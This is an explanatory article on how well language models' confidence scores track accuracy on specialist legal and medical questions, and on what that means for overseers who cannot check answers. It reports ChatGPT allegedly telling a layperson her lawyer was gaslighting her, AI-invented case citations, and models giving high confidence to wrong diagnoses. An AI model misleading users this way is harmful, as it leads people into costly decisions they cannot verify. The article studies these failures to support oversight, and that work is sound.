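# Why AI uncertainty estimates fail where overseers lack the expertise to check answers

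## Confidence, calibration and the overseer who cannot check

Uncertainty estimation for language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, studies how much confidence a model attaches to its answers and how well that confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. The confidence can be a probability, a rating, or a phrase like "almost certainly". A reader who knows the subject can often judge an answer without it. An overseer, meaning the person or system that must accept, reject or check the answer, needs it most on specialist questions, where judging an answer takes training that an educated outsider lacks.

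Graciela Dela Torre, who is not a lawyer, faced such a question in January 2025. She had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life a year earlier and now wanted to reopen the case. According to the complaint Nippon Life (2026) later filed against OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, her attorney told her she could not, because she had signed a release and the court had dismissed the suit with prejudice, meaning permanently. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to Nippon Life, ChatGPT said yes. She fired her attorneys and filed a motion to reopen that ChatGPT had drafted, with arguments under the federal rule on relief from final judgments. Three weeks later the court refused, because second thoughts about a settlement are not a valid reason to reopen a lawsuit. One of her many later filings relied on a decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that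 does not exist at the citation given.

What ChatGPT wrote to her remains an allegation. The case was still pending in October 2026, when Kalish (2026) described OpenAI's defence in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT widens access to justice and cannot have the knowledge or intent that Nippon Life's claims require. A British tribunal has made a finding about a similar litigant. In 2023 a taxpayer named Harber, appealing against a penalty, submitted nine judgments that an AI system had invented. The judge accepted that she did not know how to locate or check case law, the Law Society Gazette reported.

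Laypeople who use AI for legal problems seldom report checking its advice. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, collected 153 accounts by Reddit users who had used AI on their own legal problems. In 17.3% of them, the writer mentioned an independent check, such as a second model, an authoritative source or a professional. In a separate count, the writers of 30 of the 153 threads asked other Reddit users about the advice while the replies could still affect what they did. Some of the rest may have checked without saying so. Owens and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that people need legal expertise to judge the advice, but turned to the chatbot because they lacked it. A layperson can judge only whether the text reads like a lawyer's, whether it is specific, and whether several models agree. Appearances may even favour the AI's advice, since Schneiders,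 Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, found that laypeople who did not know the source were more willing to act on a model's legal advice than on a lawyer's.

If ChatGPT had attached a well-founded probability of 5% to its advice, Dela Torre might have gone back to her attorney. A baseless 95% would have made matters worse. The central question is whether such numbers can substitute for expertise that the overseer lacks. A pessimistic answer is that a model's confidence is unreliable exactly where overseers lack the expertise to check, but whether the two coincide so closely needs to be tested. Confidence might be just as unreliable on questions that anybody can check. It might be unreliable on all hard questions, in which case specialist fields suffer only because their questions are hard. It might also be reliable in some specialist fields but not in others.

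### Where a confidence score comes from

A language model builds its answer out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token given the ones before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers have more factors and so come out lower, which is why researchers often correct for length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only confidence signal that exists by construction. An overseer using a chatbot can't see it, because chatbots show users the text without the probabilities. It is also the probability of a particular wording, so a correct diagnosis with five natural phrasings splits its probability among them.

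Someone without access to a model's internals can estimate its confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the answers agree. If nine out of ten answers name the same drug, the confidence is 90%. For free-text answers, software must first group the answers by meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists many variants. All of them require several generations for each score, and some need an additional model to compare the results. Repeated sampling measures output consistency, which is how strongly the answers concentrate on a single option, right or wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten. When developers train a model to state its confidence, it may likewise learn to report output consistency.

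Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain, since it only requires prompting the model for a number or a rating. This works on almost any task, and the answer is what people read, along with hedges and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the number shifts with the phrasing of the prompt. When the number is bad, the model may have had no internal sign of its error, or it may have had one and expressed it badly. Token probabilities can track accuracy well when stated confidence does not, and the reverse also happens.

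A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while producing an answer, to predict whether the answer is right. It does not rely on what the model writes about itself. However, training a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong. If the overseer cannot mark them, researchers must get marked answers from experts or from another field. A probe trained on another field is subject to distribution shift, meaning that the questions it is used on differ from those it was trained on.

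A low confidence score from any of these methods does not identify the cause of the uncertainty. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is the capital of this country?", which has no single answer however much the model knows. The remedy is to ask which country the user meant. Low confidence about a rare disease may instead reflect missing knowledge, which a search of the literature could supply.

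### Calibration and overconfidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) argues that calibration matters for safety because human monitors need to know when to trust a system and when to override it, and may defer too much if they cannot tell.

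The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts *N* answers into *M* bands of confidence, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in band *m*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. An ECE of 0 means acc and conf are equal in every band. The value depends partly on how the researcher draws the bands, so small differences between studies mean little.

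Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when that difference is positive. It shows the direction of the error, which ECE does not, but it lets opposite errors cancel. For example, a model that gives 80% confidence to half of its answers and 40% to the other half, and gets 60% right in each half, has zero overconfidence but an ECE of 0.20.

Calibration describes a set of answers, so a model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated on a subset. If a model gives 1,000 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 800 are right, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But suppose 900 of those answers concern general knowledge and 747 of them are right (83%). Then only 53 of the 100 answers to specialist questions are right, and the model is overconfident by 27 percentage points on the questions where the overseer most needs its confidence estimates.

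Both measures also require a verdict of right or wrong on every answer. An overseer who cannot check answers cannot supply those verdicts and must rely on someone else's measurement, taken on questions that may differ from the overseer's own. Hendrycks and colleagues had already identified calibration on data unlike the training data as the greater challenge. Developers often don't publish even a general calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration score. They present this as an illustration and acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

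### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Discrimination is a separate property from calibration. Its usual measure is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve": the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In symbols, for a confidence score *s*:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)$$

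A value of 1 means that every right answer outranks every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe a model that gives 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell which answers are more doubtful, because they are all the same. The table below compares three invented models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The last column gives the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

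| Model | Confidence given | Right answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 60% on all 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Informative | 90% on 500, 30% on 500 | 450 and 150 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Inflated | 100% on 500, 80% on 500 | 450 and 150 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

The uniform and informative models both have perfect ECE, but only the informative one helps an overseer decide which answers to doubt. The inflated model ranks its answers as well as the informative one, so it has the same AUROC, which depends only on order. But an overseer who trusted its 80% confidence would accept a batch in which 70% of the answers are wrong. The Brier score penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, and it places the inflated model last, behind the uniform one. An expert with time to check a few answers would prefer the inflated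 model to the uniform one, because its ranking shows which answers to check first.

### What a ranking is worth

Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong and an expert can check 200. Checking at random finds 80 errors on average. Checking the least confident answers first could find more, depending on discrimination, which is how well the confidence scores separate wrong answers from right ones.

To put numbers on it, assume that the doubt scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal variance, with the wrong answers centred higher. An AUROC of 0.8 corresponds to a distance of about 1.19 standard deviations between the two centres. The expert works down from the most doubtful answer and stops after 200, at about 1.46 standard deviations above the centre for right answers. Beyond that line lie about 157 wrong answers and 43 right ones. The same calculation for other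 values gives the following:

| AUROC | Errors found in 200 checks | Errors left among the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 57 | 343 |
| 0.5 (random) | 80 | 320 |
| 0.6 | 104 | 296 |
| 0.7 | 130 | 270 |
| 0.8 | 157 | 243 |
| 0.9 | 183 | 217 |
| 1.0 (perfect) | 200 | 200 |

A ranking that scores below 0.5 is worse than random checking because it steers the expert towards right answers. At 0.8, the expert finds nearly twice as many errors as random checking would find in the same time. Even so, about 30% of the unchecked answers are still wrong, so they can't be treated as cleared. Even a perfect ranking leaves 200 errors because the expert can't check enough answers to catch them all.

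The normal curves are an assumption, and the yield at a given AUROC depends on how the scores are distributed. The informative model in the earlier table has an AUROC of 0.81, but checking 200 answers from its doubtful half would find only about 140 errors, because the scores don't distinguish between answers in that half.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful in deployment than calibration. That seems wrong for an expert short of time, because adding ten points to every score would leave the 157 unchanged. Their view fits Dela Torre's position better. She had to accept or reject one piece of advice, and she could not have learned from a ranking of a thousand others whether that advice had a 90% or a 30% chance of being right.

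### Scalable oversight

The triage example assumes an expert who can recognise an error on sight. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising a model on tasks where it knows or can do more than its supervisor, though the term's emphasis has changed over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight in training, which is close to the position of an expert who can make only 200 checks. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) applied it to systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires.

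Bowman and colleagues also set out a way to study the problem before such systems exist, taken from a proposal by Cotra. The design, known as sandwiching, places a model between non-experts, who try to get reliable answers from it, and experts, who stay away until they grade the result at the end. While they work, the non-experts have "no straightforward way to be certain" that any of their decisions is right. In Cotra's example, people without clinical training seek medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. They might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and backs with reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues warn that this could fail. One reason is that a model can give the same wrong answer consistently. Later experiments have put actual non-experts in this role.

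Practice has diverged from this research. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading AI developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that human operators may struggle to verify this arrangement. An AI overseer's verdicts also come with some level of confidence, and somebody has to establish whether that confidence is calibrated.

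### An unfamiliar field, a hard question, an overseer who cannot check

Specialist questions often combine three conditions: the field is unfamiliar to the model because its training data held little of the relevant literature, the question is hard in the sense that models often get it wrong, and the overseer cannot check the answer. When all three hold, it is easy to blame a poor confidence score on the wrong one.

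How hard a question is to answer can differ from how hard the answer is for an overseer to check. Dela Torre's question was easy for a lawyer, since her attorney dealt with it in one letter and American federal procedure is not an obscure subject, but she could not judge the answer herself. Finding the factors of a large number is hard, yet anyone with a calculator can check a proposed solution by multiplying. A small town's parking rules may be missing from a model's training data, but a resident who has the rules can look up the answer in a minute. Overseers can also lack time rather than knowledge, as the expert with 200 checks does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes AI agents that act faster than a person can review from those that operate outside the reviewer's expertise.

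The remedy depends on whether uncertainty estimates fail because the field is unfamiliar or because the questions are difficult. If unfamiliarity is the cause, measuring and correcting confidence field by field should work. If difficulty is the cause, a single correction for a whole field will still leave too much confidence on its hardest questions and too little on its easiest.

A confidence score is the same number whether a surgeon or a patient reads it, so an overseer's lack of expertise does not in itself make the score less accurate. It does prevent the overseer from noticing when the score is wrong. For confidence estimates to fail specifically where overseers cannot check, something would have to link the model's misjudgements of its own accuracy to gaps in people's expertise. Training on human feedback could be one such link, because people who cannot recognise a confident mistake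 cannot mark it down.

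## Medicine: from licensing exams to specialist questions

Medical exams let researchers test a model's confidence at several levels of difficulty within one field. The easiest common test is MedQA, a set of four-option questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Leading models now score so close to the maximum that MedQA no longer distinguishes between them, according to *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026). In *From Small to Large* (2026), each of the fourteen models compared scored between 5.5 and 16.2 percentage points lower on MedBullets, a harder set of medical exam questions, than on MedQA.

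MedXpertQA is more specialized than MedQA. According to *MedLA* (2025), its 4,460 questions cover 17 specialties, and some come from specialty board exams. If a model's confidence fails on specialist questions in particular, it should be less reliable on MedXpertQA than on MedQA.

### Looking things up only when unsure

Searching the literature before answering takes time, and an irrelevant passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Some systems therefore use adaptive retrieval, in which the model answers first and the system searches only if the confidence score falls below a threshold. This works if confidence is lower on the questions that the model would get wrong. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this, mainly with the open model Qwen2.5-32B.

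The study used 500 questions each from MedQA, MedXpertQA and the health and biology part of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. MedXpertQA offers ten options per question, and MMLU-Pro between three and ten. The main confidence score was the margin, the probability of the model's preferred answer letter minus that of its second choice. When the margin fell below the threshold, the system fetched five documents and asked the model the question again.

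| Question set | Right without retrieval | Right with retrieval every time | Change in points | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | +2.4 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro Medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | −1.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | +11.2 | 0.506 |

On the first two sets, the margin separated right answers from wrong ones well, but retrieval made little difference. On MedXpertQA, retrieval raised accuracy by 11.2 points, but the margin didn't help tell right answers from wrong ones.

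On 200 of the MedXpertQA questions, She and colleagues compared the margin with four other signals. Two of them, the highest probability and the entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the options), also use the probabilities of the answer letters. Both scored about 0.39, as did the margin and stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 5. Output consistency over five sampled answers reached only 0.522, because the model tended to repeat the same wrong answer.

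She and colleagues then tried to correct the margin. They reversed the ranking, stretched the ranks apart, gave more weight to questions that resemble MedQA, and combined stretching with weighting. The combination did best, with an AUROC of 0.507 against 0.506 for the raw margin. (They count five corrections, but one of the five in their results is the uncorrected margin.) Stretching could not have helped, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. Weighting can change the order, but a classifier trained to recognise MedQA questions scored nearly all MedXpertQA questions as equally unlike MedQA, so it could not tell which of them the model would get right. On MMLU-Pro, weighting lowered the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160. With every correction, the best threshold on MedXpertQA made the system search every time.

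### How far the collapse can be trusted

She and her colleagues call the model "well calibrated" on the two easier sets, but they report no calibration error, and AUROC measures only how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The study therefore shows that the scores could not rank the answers, but not that they were too high.

In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to state better confidence on questions about medical images. On the image questions of MedXpertQA, MedGemma-4B's calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.184, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 0.486 to 0.514. The trained model had become less sure of everything. Its lower confidence would help a patient who has a single answer, but it would barely help a specialist decide which answers to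 check.

Low accuracy also limits how high AUROC can go. Suppose Qwen2.5-32B knows some answers and guesses evenly among the ten options on the rest. To score 14.8%, it would have to know about 27 of the 500 answers and guess another 47 correctly. No confidence score can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even an ideal score would reach an AUROC of only about 0.68. On MedQA, with four options and 72.2% accuracy, the same reasoning gives a ceiling of about 0.94. Real models don't guess evenly, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that a good part of the drop would have happened even with ideal confidence scores. This limit doesn't explain the whole drop, because the actual AUROC of 0.506 is well below 0.68. The number of options can't be the whole explanation either, because MMLU-Pro has up to ten and gave the highest AUROC.

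MedXpertQA's question selection may have lowered AUROC further. *MedXpertQA* (2025) reports that several weaker models answered each candidate question four times, and that a question was dropped if any of them got it right every time. This AI filtering cut the pool from 10,146 questions to 4,737. It removed the questions that a weaker model consistently gets right, which are the ones that make a confidence score useful. A model similar to the filters will therefore look worse at judging its own answers than it would on an ordinary sample of specialist questions.

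The study's results also vary more than its conclusion suggests. She and colleagues report an AUROC for the margin on MedXpertQA of 0.506 in their main results, 0.45 in a comparison of three signals, and 0.391 on the subset of 200 questions. At about 15% accuracy, only about 30 of those 200 answers would be right, and a useless signal would then produce an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of samples. The claim that higher confidence went with wrong answers therefore has weak support, although all three figures are compatible with a useless signal.

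The retrieval results also have problems. She and colleagues report that retrieval corrected 66 MedXpertQA answers and spoiled 13, a net gain of 10.6 points on 500 questions, not the 11.2 they report. On MedQA, the counts give a gain of 1.2 points, half the reported figure. On the subset of 200, they report 17.5% accuracy for adaptive retrieval with most signals and 27.0% for searching every time. But they tried all thresholds and kept the best, and one threshold amounts to searching every time, so the best result should have been at least 27.0%. The 10,000 documents came from MedQA's training questions, so the gain is weak evidence of what searching specialist literature would add.

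More accurate confidence scores would not have helped the system much, because 85% of its first answers were wrong and it should have looked up nearly everything. Perfect scores would have saved the 13 correct answers that retrieval made wrong, or 2.6 points. She and colleagues recommend retrieving by default when nobody has tested the confidence scores on the questions at hand. Inaccurate scores would matter more to someone using them to decide which answers to accept.

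### Newer models on the same questions

Qwen2.5-32B is an old model, and 14.8% is a poor score. She and her colleagues repeated the test with five newer models, using 200 questions from each set and the models' stated confidence instead of probabilities.

| Model | MedQA: accuracy, AUROC | MMLU-Pro Medical: accuracy, AUROC | MedXpertQA: accuracy, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5%, 0.869 | 93.5%, 0.649 | 57.5%, 0.614 |
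| GLM-5.1 | 95.0%, 0.842 | 93.0%, 0.627 | 45.0%, 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0%, 0.815 | 88.0%, 0.674 | 31.0%, 0.532 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0%, 0.542 | 90.0%, 0.485 | 41.0%, 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0%, 0.461 | 92.0%, 0.529 | 30.5%, 0.493 |

These models score far above chance on MedXpertQA, so guessing explains little of their low AUROC. The same calculation as before puts their AUROC ceilings between 0.87 and 0.96, and all of them fall well short. Qwen3.7-Plus answers more than half of the questions correctly, yet its AUROC falls from 0.869 on the licensing exam to 0.614. Compared with the headline result, this is better evidence that confidence scores rank answers poorly on specialist questions.

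The results are weaker evidence that models' stated confidence ranks answers well elsewhere. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 had AUROCs near 0.5 on the licensing exam, and Kimi's was slightly higher on MedXpertQA. For these two models, stated confidence may be a poor signal on medical questions in general. The licensing-exam figures are also imprecise. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only eight of the 200 MedQA questions wrong, and with so few errors, an uninformative confidence score could get an AUROC anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7 by chance.

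The averages over the five models are 0.71 on MedQA, 0.59 on MMLU-Pro and 0.52 on MedXpertQA. More than half of the fall comes between the first two sets, but the models are about equally accurate on both, so difficulty can't explain that part. Specialisation can't either, unless the MMLU-Pro questions are more specialised than the models' high scores on them suggest. She and colleagues don't report how much retrieval helps the newer models, so their claim that confidence fails where retrieval helps most still depends on Qwen2.5-32B.

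The comparison between the sets is also limited evidence about overseers, because a patient can judge an answer from the licensing exam no better than one from MedXpertQA. By the definition used here, both sets consist of specialist questions, yet the confidence of four of the six models was informative on the licensing exam. The sets differ in how often the model is right and which physicians could check its answers.

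### A stronger model on difficult cases

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on another set of hard questions, DiagnosisArena. They used its 915 publicly released cases, which come from reports in ten leading journals and offer four possible diagnoses each. DiagnosisArena excludes cases that language models solved easily and takes its wrong options from the mistakes of reasoning models. This should make a model's confidence as unreliable on DiagnosisArena as it is on MedXpertQA.

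GPT-6 Sol named the right diagnosis in 82.4% of the cases. Its average stated confidence was 90.8%, so it was overconfident by 8.4 points, and its AUROC was 0.768. It gave at least 90% confidence to 71.1% of its answers, and 91.1% of those were right. These confidence scores could help a hospital decide which cases to send to a specialist, but if the hospital accepted every diagnosis with at least 90% confidence, about one in eleven of those would be wrong.

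The same study also tested a weaker model, Jev, on the same cases. Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, generates no text. It assigns probabilities to options that the user supplies, and its developer trained it to make those probabilities match observed frequencies. Its AUROC was 0.845 on a set of mostly licensing-exam questions but 0.645 on DiagnosisArena, where its accuracy was 59.8%. In the 17.3% of DiagnosisArena cases where Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, about one answer in four was wrong. Few laypeople could judge these specialist cases, and the model that answered more of them correctly also had the more informative confidence. Difficulty for the model seems to explain this better than the field does, though two models are too few to settle the matter.

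Even doctors might have trouble checking such answers. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also used 34 case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where readers vote for one of six diagnoses. On average, 31.2% of the votes were correct. GPT-6 Sol was right in 82.4% of the cases, with an average confidence of 94.4%. The readers chose to take part and their expertise is unknown, so the comparison doesn't measure physicians' skill, but it suggests that many voters could not have told which of the model's diagnoses to reject.

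### Questions that have no right answer

Ordinary exam questions always have a correct option, but a patient's question may rest on a false premise or leave out the fact that would decide it. Griot and colleagues built MetaMedQA, published in 2025, to test whether models notice such problems. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it adds two options to each licensing-exam question, "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". Of its 1,373 questions, 1,096 have an ordinary right answer, 115 should be answered "None of the above", and 162 should be answered "I don't know", for instance because the question is malformed or concerns an organ that does not exist. Griot and colleagues concluded that language models lack the metacognition, or judgement of their own knowledge, that reliable medical reasoning requires.

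Later models have improved, though unevenly. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports the figures below for GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.5, and Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report those for GPT-6 Sol and Jev. The last two columns show how often each model chose "None of the above" or "I don't know" when that was the correct answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
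|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 56.4% | 79.7% | 0.276 | 0.582 | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 91.2% | 0.062 | 0.819 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 97.3% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 73.9% | 8.6% |
| Jev | 74.8% | 81.1% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 53.9% | 10.5% |

GPT-6 Sol's overconfidence was concentrated in the 277 questions without an ordinary answer, a pattern not visible in its overall figures. It got 36% of these questions right, and they account for about 178 of its 237 errors. Its confidence averaged 97.3% over the whole set, so even if it gave 100% to every ordinary question, its average on these 277 was at least about 86%. It was therefore overconfident on them by at least 50 points. It answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly, so its confidence there was at most 5.4 points too high.

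These mistakes would be hard for a layperson to catch. A physician would know that an organ does not exist, or see that a question depends on a missing scan, but a layperson would see a specific answer with a high confidence score.

Abstention also depends on the prompt. With Griot and colleagues' basic prompt, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of the questions where that was the correct answer. With prompts that warned of unanswerable questions, it did so for 44.4% to 51.8%. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave no such warning. The reanalysis that included GPT-5.5 also asked the models whether they needed more information, which may have alerted them that some could be missing. The gap between 56.2% for GPT-5.5 and 8.6% for GPT-6 Sol may therefore be due as much to the prompts as to the models.

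On the 100 questions about the invented organ, Jev chose "I don't know" 10 times and "None of the above" 38 times. MetaMedQA's strict scoring counts those 38 as errors, although it is sensible to reject every claim about a fictional organ. The dangerous answers are the other 52, in which Jev picked one of the ordinary options.

### Removing the right option

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to 500 questions from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 was well calibrated on the intact questions, with 82.8% accuracy, 80.9% average confidence and an ECE of 0.040. On the altered questions, it chose the new option 19.2% of the time, but its confidence fell only to 69.1% and its ECE rose to 0.600.

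GPT-4o abstained more often, in 38.2% of cases, but was more confident in its answers. It gave a wrong answer with high confidence, which Tahermazandarani and colleagues defined as more than 80%, on 42.8% of the altered questions. GPT-5 did so on 18.6%. An overseer who accepted only answers above that threshold would have been safer with GPT-5, even though it chose a wrong option more often. The small open models were worse than both. Llama-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97.0% on the altered questions, although the probability it assigned to its chosen letter reflected some of the difficulty, averaging 28.0%.

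Tahermazandarani and colleagues present this as a test of missing clinical information, but they removed the correct answer from the options and left the description of the patient unchanged. That description was still sufficient, so a model could have worked out the right diagnosis and had no accurate option to choose. GPT-5 chose wrongly 80.8% of the time, and some of those choices may have been attempts to pick the nearest option. The large gap between its confidence and its accuracy is harder to excuse, since a model that could not find its own diagnosis on the list should have had little confidence in any other.

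A second experiment supports their case less well than they suggest. They added warnings to the intact questions, for example that some clinical details might be incomplete, and found that confidence hardly moved. The strongest warning lowered GPT-5's average confidence from 80.9% to 79.8%. But nothing was missing from these questions, and accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%, so it was appropriate for confidence to stay about the same.

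### Underconfidence and one ambiguous diagnosis

One medical test found underconfidence rather than overconfidence. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 short descriptions of invented patients and asked GPT-4.1-nano whether Alzheimer-type decline or depression explained their memory problems. Nazzal varied the strength of the evidence and whether it was clear, conflicting or incomplete, and presented each case in three formats. In the 108 trials that had a right answer, the model was correct 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, a gap of about 15 points that Nazzal calls mild underconfidence. AUROC was 0.876.

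The model's confidence also rose as the signs became clearer and fell by about five points when information was missing, but conflicting information had no measurable effect on it. When moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline appeared with signs of depression, accuracy dropped to 44.4% while confidence stayed at 72.8%. This condition had only nine trials, made from three invented patients, so the exact size of the gap means little. The good AUROC rests on equally little evidence, because the model made only seven errors in all, five of them in this condition.

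Nazzal argues that the results contradict the view that confidence in medical answers is globally uninformative. They do for a task with two possible diagnoses. The underconfidence is not good evidence of caution, because GPT-4.1-nano reported almost the same confidence on a much harder test. It is also the weakest model in the MetaMedQA table above, where its average confidence was 79.7%. Its accuracy was 93.5% on Nazzal's cases and 56.4% on MetaMedQA, so confidence near 80% was too low on the first and too high on the second. GPT-5.5 was more confident on the test where it made more mistakes. Its average confidence was 78.6% on Nazzal's cases, all of which it solved, and 91.2% on MetaMedQA.

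An overseer could correct for a fixed habit like this if someone had measured accuracy on similar questions. Without that measurement, a confidence estimate of 80% from GPT-4.1-nano might mean that it is right nearly always or about half the time.

Other evidence suggests that a model can be made to report lower confidence on questions it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model that checks its own answers for consistency. On 250 short factual questions from MedMCQA, adding the check cut ECE by 59%, although accuracy fell by 2.8 points to 44.0%. The model still answered most of the questions incorrectly, but its confidence matched its accuracy more closely.

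### Differences among specialties

A single score for medicine averages over fields as different as cardiology and speech therapy. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) broke results down by specialty. They put 1,810 questions to ten open models. The questions covered six common specialties, such as cardiology and paediatrics, and five that medical tests tend to neglect, such as occupational therapy and clinical laboratory science. Their best confidence measure was based on consistency across ten sampled answers.

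A field can be rare in medical testing without being hard for a model, so rarity alone may not explain where confidence fails. In four of the five neglected specialties, most models were about as accurate as in the common ones, or more accurate. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, scored 92.5% in clinical psychology and 78.1% in cardiology. However, the questions came from different sources, and those on the neglected specialties, some of them from mock tests and practice exams, may have been easier.

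Speech and language pathology was the exception, where all ten models scored between 27% and 35% and guessing would give 25%. The largest models did hardly better than the smallest, which is unusual enough to raise doubts about the questions or answer key as well as the models' knowledge.

Testoni and Calixto found that models did well on definitions and badly on questions about procedures and operations, and that confidence separated right from wrong answers less well on the harder kinds of question. This matches the pattern that She and colleagues found between exams, but here it appears within one collection where every question has four options. The ten-option format is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the gap between MedQA and MedXpertQA.

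Accuracy was a poor guide to which model had the best confidence scores. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B answered about 89% of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama-3.1-70B was better calibrated. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, was the best at ranking its answers by confidence but among the worst calibrated. Someone who chose a model for its exam results could easily end up with worse confidence scores.

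Testoni and Calixto also tried conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. They tuned the sets so that 90% of them should contain the right answer. DeepSeek-R1-70B met the target in all six common specialties. Llama-3.1-70B missed it in all six, with between 83.3% and 89.7% of its sets containing the right answer. A medically trained model, Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, reached 90.1% overall but only 86.2% in infectious diseases. Each specialty had at most 145 questions, so chance could explain a four-point shortfall in one specialty but probably not a shortfall in all six.

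### Medical training can make confidence worse

Several comparisons suggest that fine-tuning a model on medical material does not make it better at judging its own medical answers. In fine-tuning, developers continue to train a finished model on material from one field.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares the general model Llama-3.1-8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical data. The models first picked the correct definition of a medical term from a patient's record, then decided whether a word in such a record was jargon. The general model scored 76.1% on the first task and 58.8% on the second. UltraMedical scored 74.1% and 53.1%, and only the difference on the second task is too large to attribute to chance. UltraMedical was also more overconfident on both tasks.

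On the second task, UltraMedical got 368 words wrong that the general model got right, and 367 of them were ordinary words, such as "tablet", that it had labelled as jargon. Keng and Sun traced this tendency to parts of the network that both models share and that make the answer "jargon" more likely. Fine-tuning appeared to have strengthened these parts' influence without adding knowledge. When Keng and Sun reduced that influence, UltraMedical gained three points on the task.

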